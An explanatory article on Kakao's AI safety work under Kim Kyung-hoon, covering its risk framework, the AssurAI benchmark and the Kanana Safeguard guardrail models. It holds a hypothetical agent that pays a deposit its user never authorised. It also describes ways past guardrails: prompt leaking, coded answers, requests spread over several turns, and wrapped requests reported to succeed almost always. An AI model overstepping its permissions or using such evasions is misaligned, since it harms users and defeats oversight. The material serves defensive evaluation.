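# Kim Kyung-hoon and AI safety at Kakao: the AI Safety Initiative and the Kanana Safeguard models

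## Kim Kyung-hoon's role at Kakao and his public record

Kim Kyung-hoon (김경훈) leads AI safety at Kakao, the South Korean company that runs the messenger KakaoTalk. His Korean title is AI 세이프티 리더, which Kakao translates as AI Safety Lead in its English releases. His team looks for risks in the company's AI services and models, advises the people who build them, and works on a series of openly released models that screen conversations for harmful content. His known public remarks consist of one panel discussion, one briefing to a government council, one conference talk and three short written statements, the earliest from December 2024.

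Neither Kakao's publications nor the press reports on his appearances describe his education or earlier jobs. He is not the Korean technology executive or the news photographer of the same name.

### Kakao, KakaoTalk and Kanana

Most South Koreans use KakaoTalk, and the group behind it also runs a bank, a payment service, a taxi-hailing app, and games, entertainment and healthcare businesses. Kakao reported revenue of 2.1 trillion won and an operating profit of 277 billion won for the second quarter of 2026. When Kakao adds an AI feature to its messenger, the feature reaches people who never looked for an AI product, including children and pensioners. *AI 에이전트 위험 사전에 잡는다…카카오, 세이프티 장치 마련 속도* (박, 2026) describes one such feature, which makes AI videos from photos that people have sent each other over KakaoTalk, so a malfunction could affect family pictures.

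The underlying technology is a language model, a program that has learned patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to write replies to what a user types, one fragment at a time. Kanana is Kakao's family of AI models. Kakao gives some of them away, including two small ones with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), which it put on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, on 28 July 2026. The family also includes Kanana-o, which can produce speech.

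A language model can produce insults, sexual material or help with something illegal, and some users will try hard to make it do so. One common defence is a guardrail model, a separate AI model that checks whether the user's prompt or the assistant's answer falls into a forbidden category. It only classifies the message, and the service can then block it. Kakao's guardrail models are called Kanana Safeguard.

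By October 2026, AI agents had become the main subject of Kim's public remarks. An agent carries out a task in several steps, such as searching for a restaurant and then booking a table. This makes safety harder because an agent can do the wrong thing even when every sentence it writes is harmless.

### The ethics rules that came before the team

Kakao began writing ethics rules six years before it had an AI safety team. In January 2018 it published an Algorithm Ethics Charter, which it says was the first from a Korean company, and it later added clauses on inclusion (2019), children and teenagers (2020) and privacy (2022). In July 2022 it set up a technology ethics committee with seven of its affiliates. *2024 카카오 그룹 기술윤리 보고서* (2024), the group's annual report on technology ethics, is the source for this history and the fullest account of how Kim's team came about.

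Kakao also used automated filtering before the team existed. Since the second half of 2020, it has used Safebot to hide abusive comments on its news service. By Kakao's count, the monthly average of abusive comments that were reported by users and then removed had fallen 94.7 percent by 2023 from its level in late 2020. The figure doesn't show how much of the drop was due to Safebot rather than to other changes in how people used the comment section.

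In March 2023 the group adopted its Guidelines for Responsible AI with nine principles, and Kakao added a tenth in the autumn of 2024. The principles fall into three tiers. The first is a single universal principle, that AI work should stay within society's ethics and benefit people. The second consists of inclusiveness and human rights. The other seven principles are closer to daily practice and cover matters such as discrimination, transparency, security, privacy and user protection. Kakao's *AI ethical principles and AI risk management framework* gives all ten in English.

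In the tenth principle, on user autonomy, Kakao commits to trying to keep people from depending on AI so heavily that they lose their independence or suffer physical, mental or social harm. Kakao said it added the principle because there had been cases in which flawed technology and users' over-reliance on it together put lives at risk. The company worked on the new clause with the Korean Society of AI Ethics and presented it at a United Nations forum on business and human rights in Geneva in November 2024 (Kakao, 2024).

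For most of these principles, it would be hard to show that Kakao had broken them, because their verbs are "strive", "pursue" and "aim". On transparency, Kakao promises to explain its use of AI only as far as this "does not impair corporate competitiveness", and the company itself decides what would impair it.

Kakao wanted the principles to be more than declarations, so in November 2023 it produced a self-assessment tool of 63 questions, arranged by stage of development. In 2024 it cut this down to a checklist built around the seven points it considered essential. Before an affiliate launches an AI service, its technical or AI lead completes the checklist, its lawyers review the result and its chief executive signs it, so each launch has the backing of a named executive. The company is still assessing itself, however, and Kakao concedes that a completed checklist can't guarantee that every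 risk has been prevented.

The signed checklists go to the Group Technology Ethics Subcommittee, which replaced the older committee in April 2024. Affiliates had used the committee to share information and agree on a direction. The subcommittee has more power, because it sets one policy for the whole group and checks risks in advance. The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Publishes '2024 Group Technology Ethics Report'... Enhancing Safety and Transparency* also describes this shift. Ten companies took part in 2024, and the subcommittee met monthly. Its first chair, Lee Sang-ho, also led Kanana X, the division in charge of Kakao's AI services, so he had both authority over products and an interest in shipping them.

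### What the AI Safety team does

Kakao created the AI Safety team in the same month, April 2024, and placed it inside Kanana X. Lee therefore headed both the division that included Kim's team and the group's ethics subcommittee. The subcommittee makes policy for the whole group, while the AI Safety team examines Kakao's own services and models for technical, institutional and social risks, from planning through development.

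In 2024 the team had two task forces. The AI Guardians task force took over from a policy support group that Kakao had formed in April 2023, and it brings in colleagues from privacy, legal, security, external affairs and public relations to review services. The AI Guardrail task force builds the screening models and fits them to new services. Kim argued for spreading the work across departments in October 2026, saying that no single department can identify and judge AI risks in advance. His team coordinates the work and sends its opinion to the service's developers, who make changes. The company's risk committee and senior management make the final decision on a launch.

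The team also works with government ministries on AI policy and takes part in the trust and safety group of the AI Alliance, an international network led by IBM and Meta. Kakao has also given it the job of improving the public image of the company's AI, which fits a little awkwardly with its other work. This is relevant to Kim's published statements, since most of them reached the public through Kakao's own announcements.

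Kakao's report for 2024 also mentions seats on several government bodies, including the preparatory committee for the Korea AI Safety Institute, the state-backed body that studies and tests AI risks. The report doesn't name the people who held those seats, so there is no basis for crediting Kim with that work.

### Kim's statements and appearances

Kakao unveiled the Kakao AI Safety Initiative (Kakao ASI), its framework for managing AI risk, in October 2024 at its developer conference, if kakao 2024. Kim's team runs the initiative, but neither The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Establishes AI Risk Management System Kakao ASI... Proactive Risk Identification* nor Kakao's own report names a presenter, so the launch, too, has to be attributed to Kakao rather than to Kim.

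Kim's name appears two months later, in the ethics report of 24 December 2024. Each company in the group opens its chapter with a statement from a responsible manager, and Kim signed Kakao's. He described 2024 as the year in which generative AI reached the general public, and said Kakao had responded with a safety evaluation system, Kakao ASI and a guardrail. Kakao planned to build all three into its services and models in 2025.

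On 27 May 2025 Kakao (2025) released the three Kanana Safeguard models for anyone to use, including commercially. In the announcement, Kim promised in general terms to respond early to the demands of responsible AI by "raising awareness and developing technologies that incorporate social values". The models are better evidence of his team's approach than this comment, because outsiders can download and test them.

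He discussed openness again in August 2025 at the APEC Digital and AI Forum, a side meeting of the Asia-Pacific economic bloc. Kim was a panellist at a session hosted by Meta and led a discussion there on the value of open-source AI, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Introduces Proprietary 'Kanana' Model at APEC Digital·AI Forum*. Meta had been releasing open models for years, so his hosts were probably receptive. The newspaper does not report his arguments.

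Kim next appears in the public record nearly a year later. In July 2026 the ethics subcommittee, by then renamed the AI & Technology Ethics Subcommittee, presented a panel of seven outside advisers. *Kakao Launches External Advisory Panel on AI Ethics* (Lee, 2026) shows Kim in the group photograph and gives his title in the caption. The Kim quoted in the article is Kim Se-woong, the subcommittee's chair.

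Kim then made three public appearances in eight weeks. On 18 August 2026, Kakao published safety test results for the two small Kanana-2 models it had released in July. *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation*, in The Asia Business Daily, reported that Kakao ran the tests on its own evaluation platform and that both models came first overall against foreign models of similar size. Kim called this an example of Kakao checking its open models on its own initiative and disclosing the results. In the statement carried by Edaily, he said the company would establish "safety verification as a core step in the model release process". This is the most concrete commitment he has made in public, but it concerns future releases. Kakao published these results three weeks after the models, and said it planned to introduce regular testing before release.

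Nine days later, on 27 August, he briefed a council run by South Korea's broadcasting and communications regulator. The council brings together officials, companies, academics and civic groups to advise on protecting users of AI services. 박 (2026) reports in *AI가 쏟아내는 불법·유해정보…가드레일로 막는다* that he surveyed guardrail technology, explained how companies apply it and introduced Kanana Safeguard. The briefing matters mainly because the council was looking for ways to limit illegal and harmful material from AI services, and he showed it Kakao's models as a working example.

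His fullest public account of the team's work is the talk he gave on 13 October 2026 at Kakao's developer conference, if(kakao)26, in Yongin. He presented version 2.0 of Kakao ASI, which extends the framework to agents, and said that Kakao would need a way to detect when an agent goes beyond what its user has allowed. He described this as future work, to be finished and put into services as soon as possible.

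Ha Jin-hwa, a senior manager for AI communications at Kakao, gave a separate session on a related topic that same week, and the two are easy to mix up. Ha's session was on how to respond to autonomous agents that break ethical rules, the subject of 최 (2026), *사람 대신 일하는 AI, 통제는 어떻게…카카오, 윤리 원칙 마련*. Ha has represented Kakao's ethics work for longer than Kim has been visible, including at an international event in December 2023. Kakao argued there that appointing departments or officers for AI ethics can make users safer, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kakao Shares AI Ethics Policy at International Event*. Four months later, Kakao created the AI Safety team, which Kim leads.

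It is unclear where that team will sit in the future. In late 2026 Kakao was discussing a spin-off and announced meetings about it with employees and retail shareholders. The last document that shows where AI Safety sits within the company is the December 2024 report, which puts it under Kanana X. Press reports on Kim's 2026 appearances give his title but not the division above him.

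## The Kakao AI Safety Initiative: how risks are found, tested and approved

The Kakao AI Safety Initiative (Kakao ASI) of October 2024 has three elements. The company's ten AI ethics principles are the basis for decisions. In the risk management cycle, staff routinely identify, assess and respond to risks, then check them again. Risk governance determines who reviews the findings and who may approve a release. Kakao applies the framework to the whole life of an AI system, from design and testing to deployment, monitoring and updates.

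The framework's value depends mostly on the cycle and the governance, because they are supposed to be able to delay a launch and a principle can't do that on its own.

### Risks from the AI and risks from people

Kakao sorts risks by cause, classing those caused by AI as technical and those caused by humans as ethical. The human causes include negligence and honest mistakes as well as abuse, according to The Asia Business Daily's report on the launch. Kakao expects this classification to help staff choose a suitable assessment, set priorities and prepare a response quickly.

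A model that makes up a shop's refund policy clearly has a technical fault, and a person who uses an image generator to make a fake nude of a classmate is clearly an ethical risk in Kakao's sense. Sangho Lee, Kakao's performance lead for AI quality and safety, gave examples of both kinds at the company's 2025 developer conference. According to a company press release (Kakao, 2025), he said that models lose some information when they store it and so state falsehoods later, that harmful material from the training data can resurface, and that a conversational interface is easy to misuse.

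The division can be difficult to apply. Suppose a user asks how many painkillers they can take in a day and forgets to mention a cold remedy that contains the same drug. The model states the usual maximum without asking about other medicines, as a pharmacist would, and the user takes too much. A human caused the harm by making a mistake, but the model also failed to ask a necessary question, and the product team released it without catching this.

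Kakao's public description has no rule for labeling a risk with several causes. The label matters because it suggests the fix. Blaming the user's carelessness may make a warning under the chat window seem sufficient, while blaming the model means the team has to train it to ask and test whether it does. Training and testing the model is the better fix, because Kakao can change its model but can't make every KakaoTalk user careful.

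Bias is similarly hard to classify. Kakao gives the example of models that learn and amplify the biases in their training data. The machine's output reflects bias that came from people, and most readers would call the result an ethical problem whichever of them caused it. The division probably works best as two questions to ask about every risk.

### Naver began with loss of control

Naver, the South Korean search company that also builds large language models, published its *AI Safety Framework* in June 2024, four months before Kakao's (NAVER, 2024). It is organised around two risks, both much larger than those Kakao started from. The first is loss of control, in which AI systems severely disempower the human species, and the second is misuse, in which people use AI for purposes such as making biochemical weapons.

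Naver aims to evaluate its most capable systems for the risk of loss of control every three months, or sooner if their performance rises sixfold. It uses training compute as a rough indicator of capability. It assesses the risk of misuse by considering whether a system has a general or special purpose and whether it has a high need for safeguards. Naver releases a general-purpose system with a low need and then monitors it, but withholds one with a high need until it has added protection. It opens a special-purpose system only to authorised users if the need is low, and doesn't deploy it if the need is high.

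Kakao's public description of ASI includes no testing interval and no condition under which the company would refuse to release a model. This makes it harder to hold Kakao to its framework than to hold Naver to its rules. But from the start, Kakao's framework focused more than Naver's on the problems that usually occur in a consumer service, such as biased answers and privacy leaks.

The two companies' approaches have since become more similar. In July 2026 Naver released version 2.0 of its framework, which 유 (2026) describes in *AI 안전성도 '셀프 점검'에서 외부 검증으로···네카오 대응은*. Naver widened the framework from models to users and services. It now sorts service risks into 110 detailed items, which it manages from planning until after launch. Three months later Kakao extended its own framework to agents, where human control is a central concern.

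### Who approves a release

Kakao described three levels of governance in its 2024 ethics report. AI Safety carries out the risk management cycle, shares the results and keeps the framework up to date. The Enterprise Risk Management (ERM) Committee, one level up, has handled all types of risk across the company since December 2022 and, as of 2024, held regular monthly meetings. The committee reviews the assessment, must agree with it, and identifies questions that senior management needs to decide. Senior management then gives final approval to release a model.

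Naver also has three levels, but its board or risk management committee makes the final decisions. At Kakao, management makes them and is also responsible for releasing products. A board is further from the pressure to release, at least formally.

Kim described the daily workflow in his October 2026 talk. In 박's report, it runs as follows:

1. AI Safety judges in advance what risks an AI service might carry.
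2. It sends its opinion and guidance to the team that is building the service.
3. The service team makes changes.
4. When the risk has come down to an acceptable level, AI Safety reports this upwards.
5. The company-wide risk organisation gives its approval, and the service goes out.

The 2024 version began with a request from the service team, and AI Safety gave a final opinion after the changes. This final review is valuable because a team could otherwise accept the advice but follow only part of it. The weakness is that Kakao has not published a definition of "acceptable", so outsiders can't tell how much risk a service may still carry when it reaches step four.

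The video feature that works on photos sent over KakaoTalk shows why Kim wants several departments involved. A privacy specialist would ask whose faces are in the photos, a lawyer would ask who owns them, and a security engineer would ask whether someone could access the files without permission. Each could miss risks that the others would notice. Kim's point is about finding risks, though, and doesn't settle who should make the final decision when the departments disagree.

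Full review takes time, and Kakao accepts that not every service can easily go through it, so it gives teams guidelines beforehand to help them reduce risks themselves. The guidelines include the group's core checklist for safe AI, a policy on using generative AI at work, and guidance on developing generative AI services, on transparency and on using AI safely in development. Kim said demand for such guidelines was growing and Kakao would keep improving them.

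This is a sensible way to use a small number of reviewers, but it depends heavily on how services are sorted. KakaoBank, the group's bank, has a published rule that rates each AI model as high, medium or low risk. High- and medium-risk models must meet a list of requirements at every stage of their life, and high-risk models also need approval from the bank's chief AI governance officer. For low-risk models, the list is voluntary. Kakao has described no comparable rule for its own services, so it is unclear which of them get the full review and which rely on a checklist that their developers fill in.

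### From hand scoring to an evaluation platform

Kakao used to assess models by hand. Staff gave each model a set of test prompts, collected the answers, judged the dangers in them and scored each one. That became impractical as models and services multiplied, so Kakao built a platform, provisionally named the Kakao AI Safety Evaluation Platform, to run tests under various controlled conditions. Developers use the results as a reference, and the company keeps the logs to guide later decisions. In describing the platform, Kim mentioned no minimum score that a model must reach before release.

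Kakao has two test sets for this work. It designed the first around Korean society and the particular features of its services. This set may be more useful for a launch decision, since a restaurant assistant and a companion chatbot fail in different ways, but Kim described it too briefly for outsiders to judge its quality. The second is AssurAI, a public benchmark (a fixed set of test items for comparing models).

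Lim, Han and colleagues (2025) explain in *AssurAI* how they built the test dataset. They come from KAIST and two other universities, the Telecommunications Technology Association, the data company Selectstar and Kakao. Kim is one of the three from Kakao. The group chose 35 risk factors from two international lists, based on their relevance to Korea and how easily one could build test data for them. The factors include weapons, hate speech, child abuse, overreliance on AI and the loss of human autonomy.

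Researchers wrote the first tenth of the items by hand, and paid crowd workers wrote the rest using those as examples. Three people labelled each item independently, and outside experts checked for errors and bias. Kakao's role was to test the data on commercial AI models and report back to the designers. The finished set has 11,480 items, of which 9,560 are text, the same number Kakao gives for its own test. The rest are requests for images, video or audio.

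The prompts come in eight types. About a third simply ask a question. Others give the model a role to play or steer a conversation towards a dangerous subject over several turns. This variety is useful because someone who wants harmful material will often ask indirectly after a blunt request fails.

Grading tens of thousands of answers by hand is laborious, so a second language model does it. This judge model receives the prompt, the answer and the scoring rules, and returns a score. Lim and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to score text from 1 (risky) to 5 (safe). The method is cheap and applies the same rules to every model. It also repeats the judge's mistakes across many answers, so if the judge doesn't recognise a Korean slur, every model that uses the slur gets too high a score.

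### The Kanana-2 scores

For its August 2026 test of the two small Kanana-2 models, Kakao used AssurAI with a language model as judge. The rivals were Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen. The Asia Business Daily gives the overall scores:

| Size class | Kanana-2 | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion parameters | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.58 |
| 3 billion parameters | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.62 |

Kanana-2's lead over Qwen is fairly large, but its lead over Gemma is small, especially in the lower class. In the AssurAI paper, Lim and colleagues tested four open models on a five-point scale and got averages of 3.90 for EXAONE 3.5, 3.87 for Qwen 2.5, 3.79 for Mistral and 3.30 for Llama 3.1. Llama was clearly lower, but across the 35 risk factors their statistical test found no significant difference among the other three, even though EXAONE led Mistral by 0.11 points. If Kakao rescaled those scores to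 a maximum of 1, Kanana-2's lead of 0.02 over the smaller Gemma equals at most 0.10 points on the original scale. With 9,560 items, the lead might well reappear in a second run, but it is weak evidence that Kanana-2 is safer than Gemma across the risk factors.

An average can also hide a serious failure. With equal weights, a model that scored 0.72 on 34 of the risk factors and 0.10 on the remaining one, child sexual abuse, would still average 0.70. It would tie with Kanana-2 in the table, though no sensible company would release it to teenagers.

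Scores by category are therefore more informative. Kakao regrouped the 35 factors into five categories: social risks, sexual content and child protection, crime and illegal activities, violence, and infringement of rights. 변 (2026) includes the company's chart of the results in *카카오 카나나2, 안전성서 구글·알리바바 AI 제쳤다*. Kim Hyun-ah (2026) reports in *Kakao’s Lightweight Language Model ‘Kanana-2’ Outperforms Global Models in Safety Assessment* that the smaller model did well on crime, and that the larger one beat both rivals on sexual content and child protection and on infringement of rights. She mentions no lead for either model on social risks or violence.

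Kakao helped build the benchmark, owns the platform, chose the competitors and announced the winner. This doesn't make the results false. AssurAI's data and method are public, and a Korean test is right for a company with mostly Korean users. But Google and Alibaba had no part in the design, and a model built for Korean has an advantage over models built for many languages. A model can probably also raise its safety score by refusing more requests, and the published results include no measure of helpfulness that would reveal this. Joint testing with the Korea AI Safety Institute is the obvious way to get a more independent assessment.

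The test covered only the models' written output. Kakao said it wanted to extend its evaluations to models that handle images and sound, and to agents.

### Version 2.0 and the delegated scope of an agent

The company developed Kakao ASI 2.0 because of AI agents. The new version keeps the ethics principles as its foundation and refines the risk management cycle. Kakao now divides risks into three types, five risks and twelve detailed risks. It writes a separate test scenario for each risk and draws up guidelines for technical countermeasures.

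박's report gives these numbers but does not name the risks. In *카카오 "AI 윤리, 선언만으론 부족"…서비스 전 과정 위험 관리*, 박 (2026) reports that Kim's colleague Ha Jin-hwa listed five areas at the same conference: who holds control, what goals the agent pursues, what permissions it has, what resources it consults and how it interacts with others. These may be the five risks of version 2.0, but Kakao has not said so.

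Kim said that for a conversational AI, checking its output is enough. Because an agent acts in stages, he argued, Kakao needs a mechanism that detects at each stage whether the agent has left its delegated scope, the range of actions the user has permitted.

For example, suppose a user tells an agent to book a table for four near the office on Friday evening, for no more than 40,000 won a head. The agent searches for restaurants and checks the user's calendar, which the user has allowed it to read. The best restaurant requires a deposit of 100,000 won, and the agent pays it with a stored card. It then reports that it has booked a table for four at seven o'clock.

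A guardrail model that screens text for harmful content would not block that report, because it is true and polite. A check at each stage would stop the agent at the deposit, because the user had asked for a booking and had never mentioned a payment. The agent could then take a few seconds to ask permission before paying the 100,000 won.

The hard part is telling what the user has permitted, because people give short instructions and leave most of the limits unsaid. Some users would think it obvious that booking a table includes paying a normal deposit, and would be annoyed to be asked. Asking at every step would save the user little work, but an agent that guesses will sometimes spend money without permission. Kim has not explained publicly how Kakao would decide what a user has permitted.

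Checking each step separately can also miss problems that arise only from several steps together. For example, the agent might reserve tables at three restaurants to be sure of getting one, then fail to cancel the other two. Each booking is within what the user asked for, but the three together aren't. Ha said in her talk that a single answer can be normal while the connected chain of actions is faulty. A good detector would have to examine what the agent has already done as well as its next step.

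In October 2026, much of this was still planned. The review workflow, guidelines and evaluation platform were in use, and Kakao had published results for text models, but the detector was not ready. Two days after Kim's talk, Kakao announced that it had matched Ha's five areas to countermeasures such as human oversight, emergency controls and limits on permissions. 최 reports that a new checklist will turn these countermeasures into a procedure by the end of 2026. Teams will record a service's features, screen it for risks, check the relevant controls and reach a verdict. The screening step might also provide the missing rule for deciding which services need a full review.

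Kakao's plans for agents were well ahead of this work. The detector was still missing more than a year after Kakao's September 2025 conference, where the company described a user typing a request to message their parents and ChatGPT inside KakaoTalk sending the message through a connected tool.

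## Kanana Safeguard: models that screen prompts and answers

Kakao's detector for agents was still a plan in October 2026, but its guardrail models have been public since May 2025. A service can run a guardrail model on the user's prompt before the assistant receives it and on the assistant's answer before the user sees it. If the model flags a message, the service can block it, show a warning or send a standard reply.

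The main alternative is to train the assistant itself to refuse harmful requests, which researchers call alignment. Lee, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *SGuard-v1*, describe alignment as the primary defence but an imperfect one, because some users find prompts that get around it. They build guardrails at Samsung SDS, so they have a product to promote, but few people in the field would disagree. A guardrail doesn't change the assistant, so a company can update the guardrail or attach it to a different assistant without retraining the assistant. This helps teams that build a service on someone else's model. However, a guardrail can block a bad answer but can't write a better one, such as the kind reply and helpline number that someone who writes about suicide needs.

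Kakao's *AI's self-protection system*, the company's technical account of the models, explains why checking only the answers isn't enough, though it would take fewer resources. A user can tell the assistant to write in code or to swap a dangerous word for a harmless one. The answer then looks innocent, and the signs of misuse are in the prompt.

### Three models instead of one

| Model | Parameters | What it checks | What it looks for |
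|---|---|---|---|
| Kanana Safeguard | 8 billion | Prompts and answers | Hate, bullying, sexual content, crime, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, misinformation |
| Kanana Safeguard-Siren | 8 billion | Prompts | Adult-only material, requests for expert advice, personal information, intellectual property |
| Kanana Safeguard-Prompt | 2.1 billion | Prompts | Attempts to manipulate the assistant |

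Kakao started from the risk categories of MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI tests, and added Korean ones, according to *Kanana Safeguard 8B*, a summary by the hosting company Featherless of Kakao's published description of the model (its model card). Siren's age category follows South Korea's Juvenile Protection Act and includes alcohol, tobacco and gambling. Its expert advice category covers medicine, law, tax and finance.

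Kakao built separate models partly because the risks differ in kind. It feared that a single model would blur the criteria for recognising, for example, sexual content and attempts to hijack the assistant. An outside measurement gives this some support. Mozilla.ai, which maintains a software library of guardrails, reports in its documentation page *Kanana Safeguard* that the model caught only 35 percent of the attacks in one set of manipulative prompts. The model tested was apparently the 8-billion-parameter harmful-content model, which Kakao didn't design to detect such attacks.

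Kakao also argues that some questions are risky whatever the assistant replies, so a model can judge them from the prompt alone, while for others it also needs the reply. In Kakao's example, a user suggests secretly photographing a test paper while the teacher isn't looking, and the assistant could either help or talk the user out of it.

The remaining reason is cost, since larger models tend to judge better but are slower and more expensive to run. Kakao used 8 billion parameters for judgments it thought were complex and 2.1 billion for detecting attacks, which it thought was simpler.

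### From the prompt to the verdict

If a user asks the assistant how to steal a friend's belongings without being noticed, Kanana Safeguard may classify the prompt as unsafe and give it the code for crime. A service that blocks the prompt at this point saves the computation needed to generate an answer.

A service can also let the assistant reply and then have the model judge the prompt and the answer together. If the assistant advises the user to slip the item into a bag while the friend is away, the exchange is unsafe. The same prompt is part of a safe exchange if the assistant declines or replies that stealing is illegal and betrays the friend's trust. This takes more computation, but it lets a good reply reach the user, who may learn more from it than from an error message.

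For example, if a user who has hurt a hand asks whether they can disinfect it at home with soju, the Korean spirit, Siren flags the question as a request for expert advice before the assistant answers, because a wrong answer could injure the user. Kakao suggests that a service might warn the user at this stage. A warning is much better than a block here, since the user has done nothing wrong and needs to hear that ordinary soju is too weak to disinfect a wound. Developers should therefore handle the questions Siren flags with care rather than automatically refuse them.

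All three models give their verdict as a single token, one of the fragments of text in which a language model writes. Each additional token requires another pass through the model's parameters. Kakao's labels would normally take three to six tokens. The company made each label one token during training, so the model writes its verdict in one step and always in the same form, though it still has to read the whole message. Writing fewer tokens helps because screening both sides of a chat means three jobs for every request (checking the prompt, writing the answer and checking the answer), and a busy service handles hundreds or thousands of requests at once.

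The models' short verdict doesn't include a confidence score, so Mozilla.ai's library returns no score for them. Samsung SDS's guardrail gives one for each category. With such scores, a homework app could block anything even slightly sexual, while a bookshop's assistant could allow more. A developer who runs Kakao's open models could calculate probabilities from the underlying numbers with some extra work.

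Kakao warns that "SAFE" means only that a message falls into none of the categories that the particular model covers, not that the message is safe. For example, Kanana Safeguard could label a request to copy out an entire copyrighted novel "SAFE", because intellectual property is on Siren's list instead. A risk on none of the lists can pass all three models. Kakao could have avoided some confusion with a label such as "no listed risk".

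The models also classify each exchange without using the earlier conversation, so a user who spreads a harmful request over five harmless-looking messages could get a "SAFE" verdict on each one.

### Korean data and the trouble with translation

Most guardrail models from large technology companies were developed in an English-speaking environment. Kakao argues that they miss Korean honorifics, metaphors and internet slang, as well as risks specific to Korean culture. It therefore made most of its training data itself. Professional labellers wrote high-quality examples, and the company created more by altering these and adding noise. It also added some public data. The examples include safe answers to harmful questions, which teach the model not to classify an answer as unsafe just because its topic is alarming.

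The Prompt model was harder to build. Kakao says that over 90 percent of the development time went into data, because the public collections of attacks that it could use commercially were in English, Chinese and other foreign languages. The team first asked a language model to translate them, but it tended to follow the instructions in the attacks instead. Older machine translation software didn't have this problem, but it lost nuances, and an attack that depends on subtle wording may no longer be an attack in Korean. If that text is still labeled "malicious", a model trained on it learns to treat harmless prompts as attacks.

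Lee and colleagues at Samsung SDS had a similar problem when their translator turned an English question about making someone feel insecure into a Korean one about keeping someone from feeling insecure. They used a second language model to compare each translation with the original and correct it. Kakao used a language model to find translations that no longer matched their labels, then retranslated or deleted them.

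Foreign datasets also contained very few examples of prompt leaking, in which a user tries to get the assistant to reveal its hidden instructions. Specialists at Kakao wrote some examples by hand and generated more with a language model. The better data let the team start from a smaller base model, and the finished model is more than 20 times smaller than the first prototype.

Korean test data was scarce too, so Kakao built its own and sorted it by difficulty:

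- **Pass Required:** core cases that follow directly from the policy and that the model must get right.
- **Easy:** clear and simple risks.
- **Hard:** ambiguous wording that the model can judge only from context.
- **Challenge:** long, complicated sentences or sentences with errors.

This design is sensible because a model that fails an obvious case shouldn't be able to make up for it by doing well on obscure ones. However, Kakao's published summary scores don't separate the four levels, so readers can't tell whether a model's mistakes were on obvious or obscure cases.

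### Precision, recall and Kakao's choice

Precision is the share of flagged items that the filter was right to flag. Recall is the share of bad items that it caught. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only when both are high.

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 prompts are attacks. A cautious filter flags 40 prompts, 38 of which are attacks. Its precision is 38/40, or 0.95, and its recall is 38/50, or 0.76, which gives an F1 of 0.84. A broader filter flags 70 prompts, 48 of which are attacks, so its precision is 0.69, its recall is 0.96 and its F1 is 0.80. The cautious filter has the higher F1 and blocks two harmless prompts, compared with 22 for the broader filter, but it misses 12 attacks instead of two.

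Kakao chose to launch the Prompt model with high precision and improve recall in later updates. It did so because the model blocks messages before the assistant can answer, so wrongly blocking a message immediately spoils the service for an innocent user. If an attack does get through, the harmful-content model can still catch the assistant's answer. Kakao's English page mistranslates precision as "accuracy" and recall as "reproducibility".

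Kakao's case is stronger when attacks are rare. A rate of only 100 attacks in 100,000 prompts seems more realistic for a messenger that most of the country uses. With the same error rates, the cautious filter would then wrongly block about 210 harmless prompts, while the broad filter would block about 2,300 to catch 20 more attacks.

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models*, which compares 14 models on 79,331 samples, takes the opposite view. It treats recall as the critical measure, on the grounds that missing harmful content is a greater risk than raising a false alarm. That is reasonable when no later check follows the filter, or when the missed item is an instruction for a weapon, but less convincing for an early filter in front of a restaurant assistant.

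Kakao's backup has gaps, though. An answer that reveals the assistant's hidden instructions is neither hateful nor criminal, so it fits none of the seven categories that the harmful-content model checks. An answer in code may also pass, which was Kakao's argument for screening prompts. If the Prompt model misses one of these attacks, the attack may well succeed, and a filter that puts precision first misses more attacks.

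### Kakao's scores and other companies' tests

On Kakao's internal Korean test, Kanana Safeguard had an F1 of 0.946 and beat Meta's Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and OpenAI's general-purpose GPT-4o, which was given no examples of the task. Featherless' *Kanana Safeguard-Siren* lists Siren's score as 0.926, compared with 0.862 for GPT-4o, 0.692 for Llama Guard 3 and 0.652 for ShieldGemma. Siren leads Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma by a wide margin partly because their makers used their own lists of risks, so a model that allows a question about beer isn't malfunctioning just because Korean law restricts alcohol to adults.

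Three other Korean developers have tested the harmful-content model: Samsung SDS, the telecoms company KT in its *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025), and MarkrAI, which makes a competing guardrail called K-SafeGuard. The table gives F1 scores. For comparison, Samsung SDS also tested Llama Guard 4, and the other two tested Llama Guard 3.

| Test | Kanana Safeguard | Tester's own model | Llama Guard |
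|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues, own Korean data | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Lee and colleagues, average of five English sets | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| KT, own Korean data | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| KT, public Korean ethics questions | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.83 |
| MarkrAI, English prompts translated into Korean | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.77 |

In every row the tester's own model came first or practically tied for first, so these results deserve some skepticism. The comparison between Kakao's model and Llama Guard is more trustworthy because the testers built neither. Kakao's model beat Llama Guard on four of the five tests, including the English one, which supports the claim that it is a good guardrail for Korean. The exception is the public set of ethics questions, the largest of KT's tests with 29,146 items.

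The rows differ partly because there is no common standard for testing guardrails, which Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* also points out. Each developer decides what counts as harmful. KT, for example, includes claims that an AI has feelings, which Kakao's seven categories don't mention.

KT also tested the models on partial answers, in steps of 100 characters, because many assistants display answers as they write them. Kanana Safeguard's F1 fell from 0.93 to 0.90 on KT's own data and from 0.80 to 0.74 on the ethics questions. A service that checked only complete answers would avoid this loss, but its users would wait longer to see them.

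The Prompt model did considerably worse. On three Korean sets of attacks and harmless prompts, Lee and colleagues measured an average F1 of 0.63, against 0.86 for their own filter, 0.64 for Amazon's and 0.49 for Microsoft's. Kakao's model missed 40 percent of the attacks on average. A design that puts precision first could explain the missed attacks, but not why the model also flagged 28 percent of the harmless prompts in those sets. On a separate collection of ordinary Korean questions, it flagged 5 percent, which would still be enough to annoy users of a popular service.

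Samsung SDS then ran all three Kakao models together against Korean attacks of increasing complexity. About 18 percent of the plain harmful requests succeeded, as did 8 percent of the next type and 99.7 percent of the most complex type, which wraps the request in distracting material. On these, Samsung SDS's content filter did just as badly alone, but adding its attack filter reduced their success rate to 0.5 percent.

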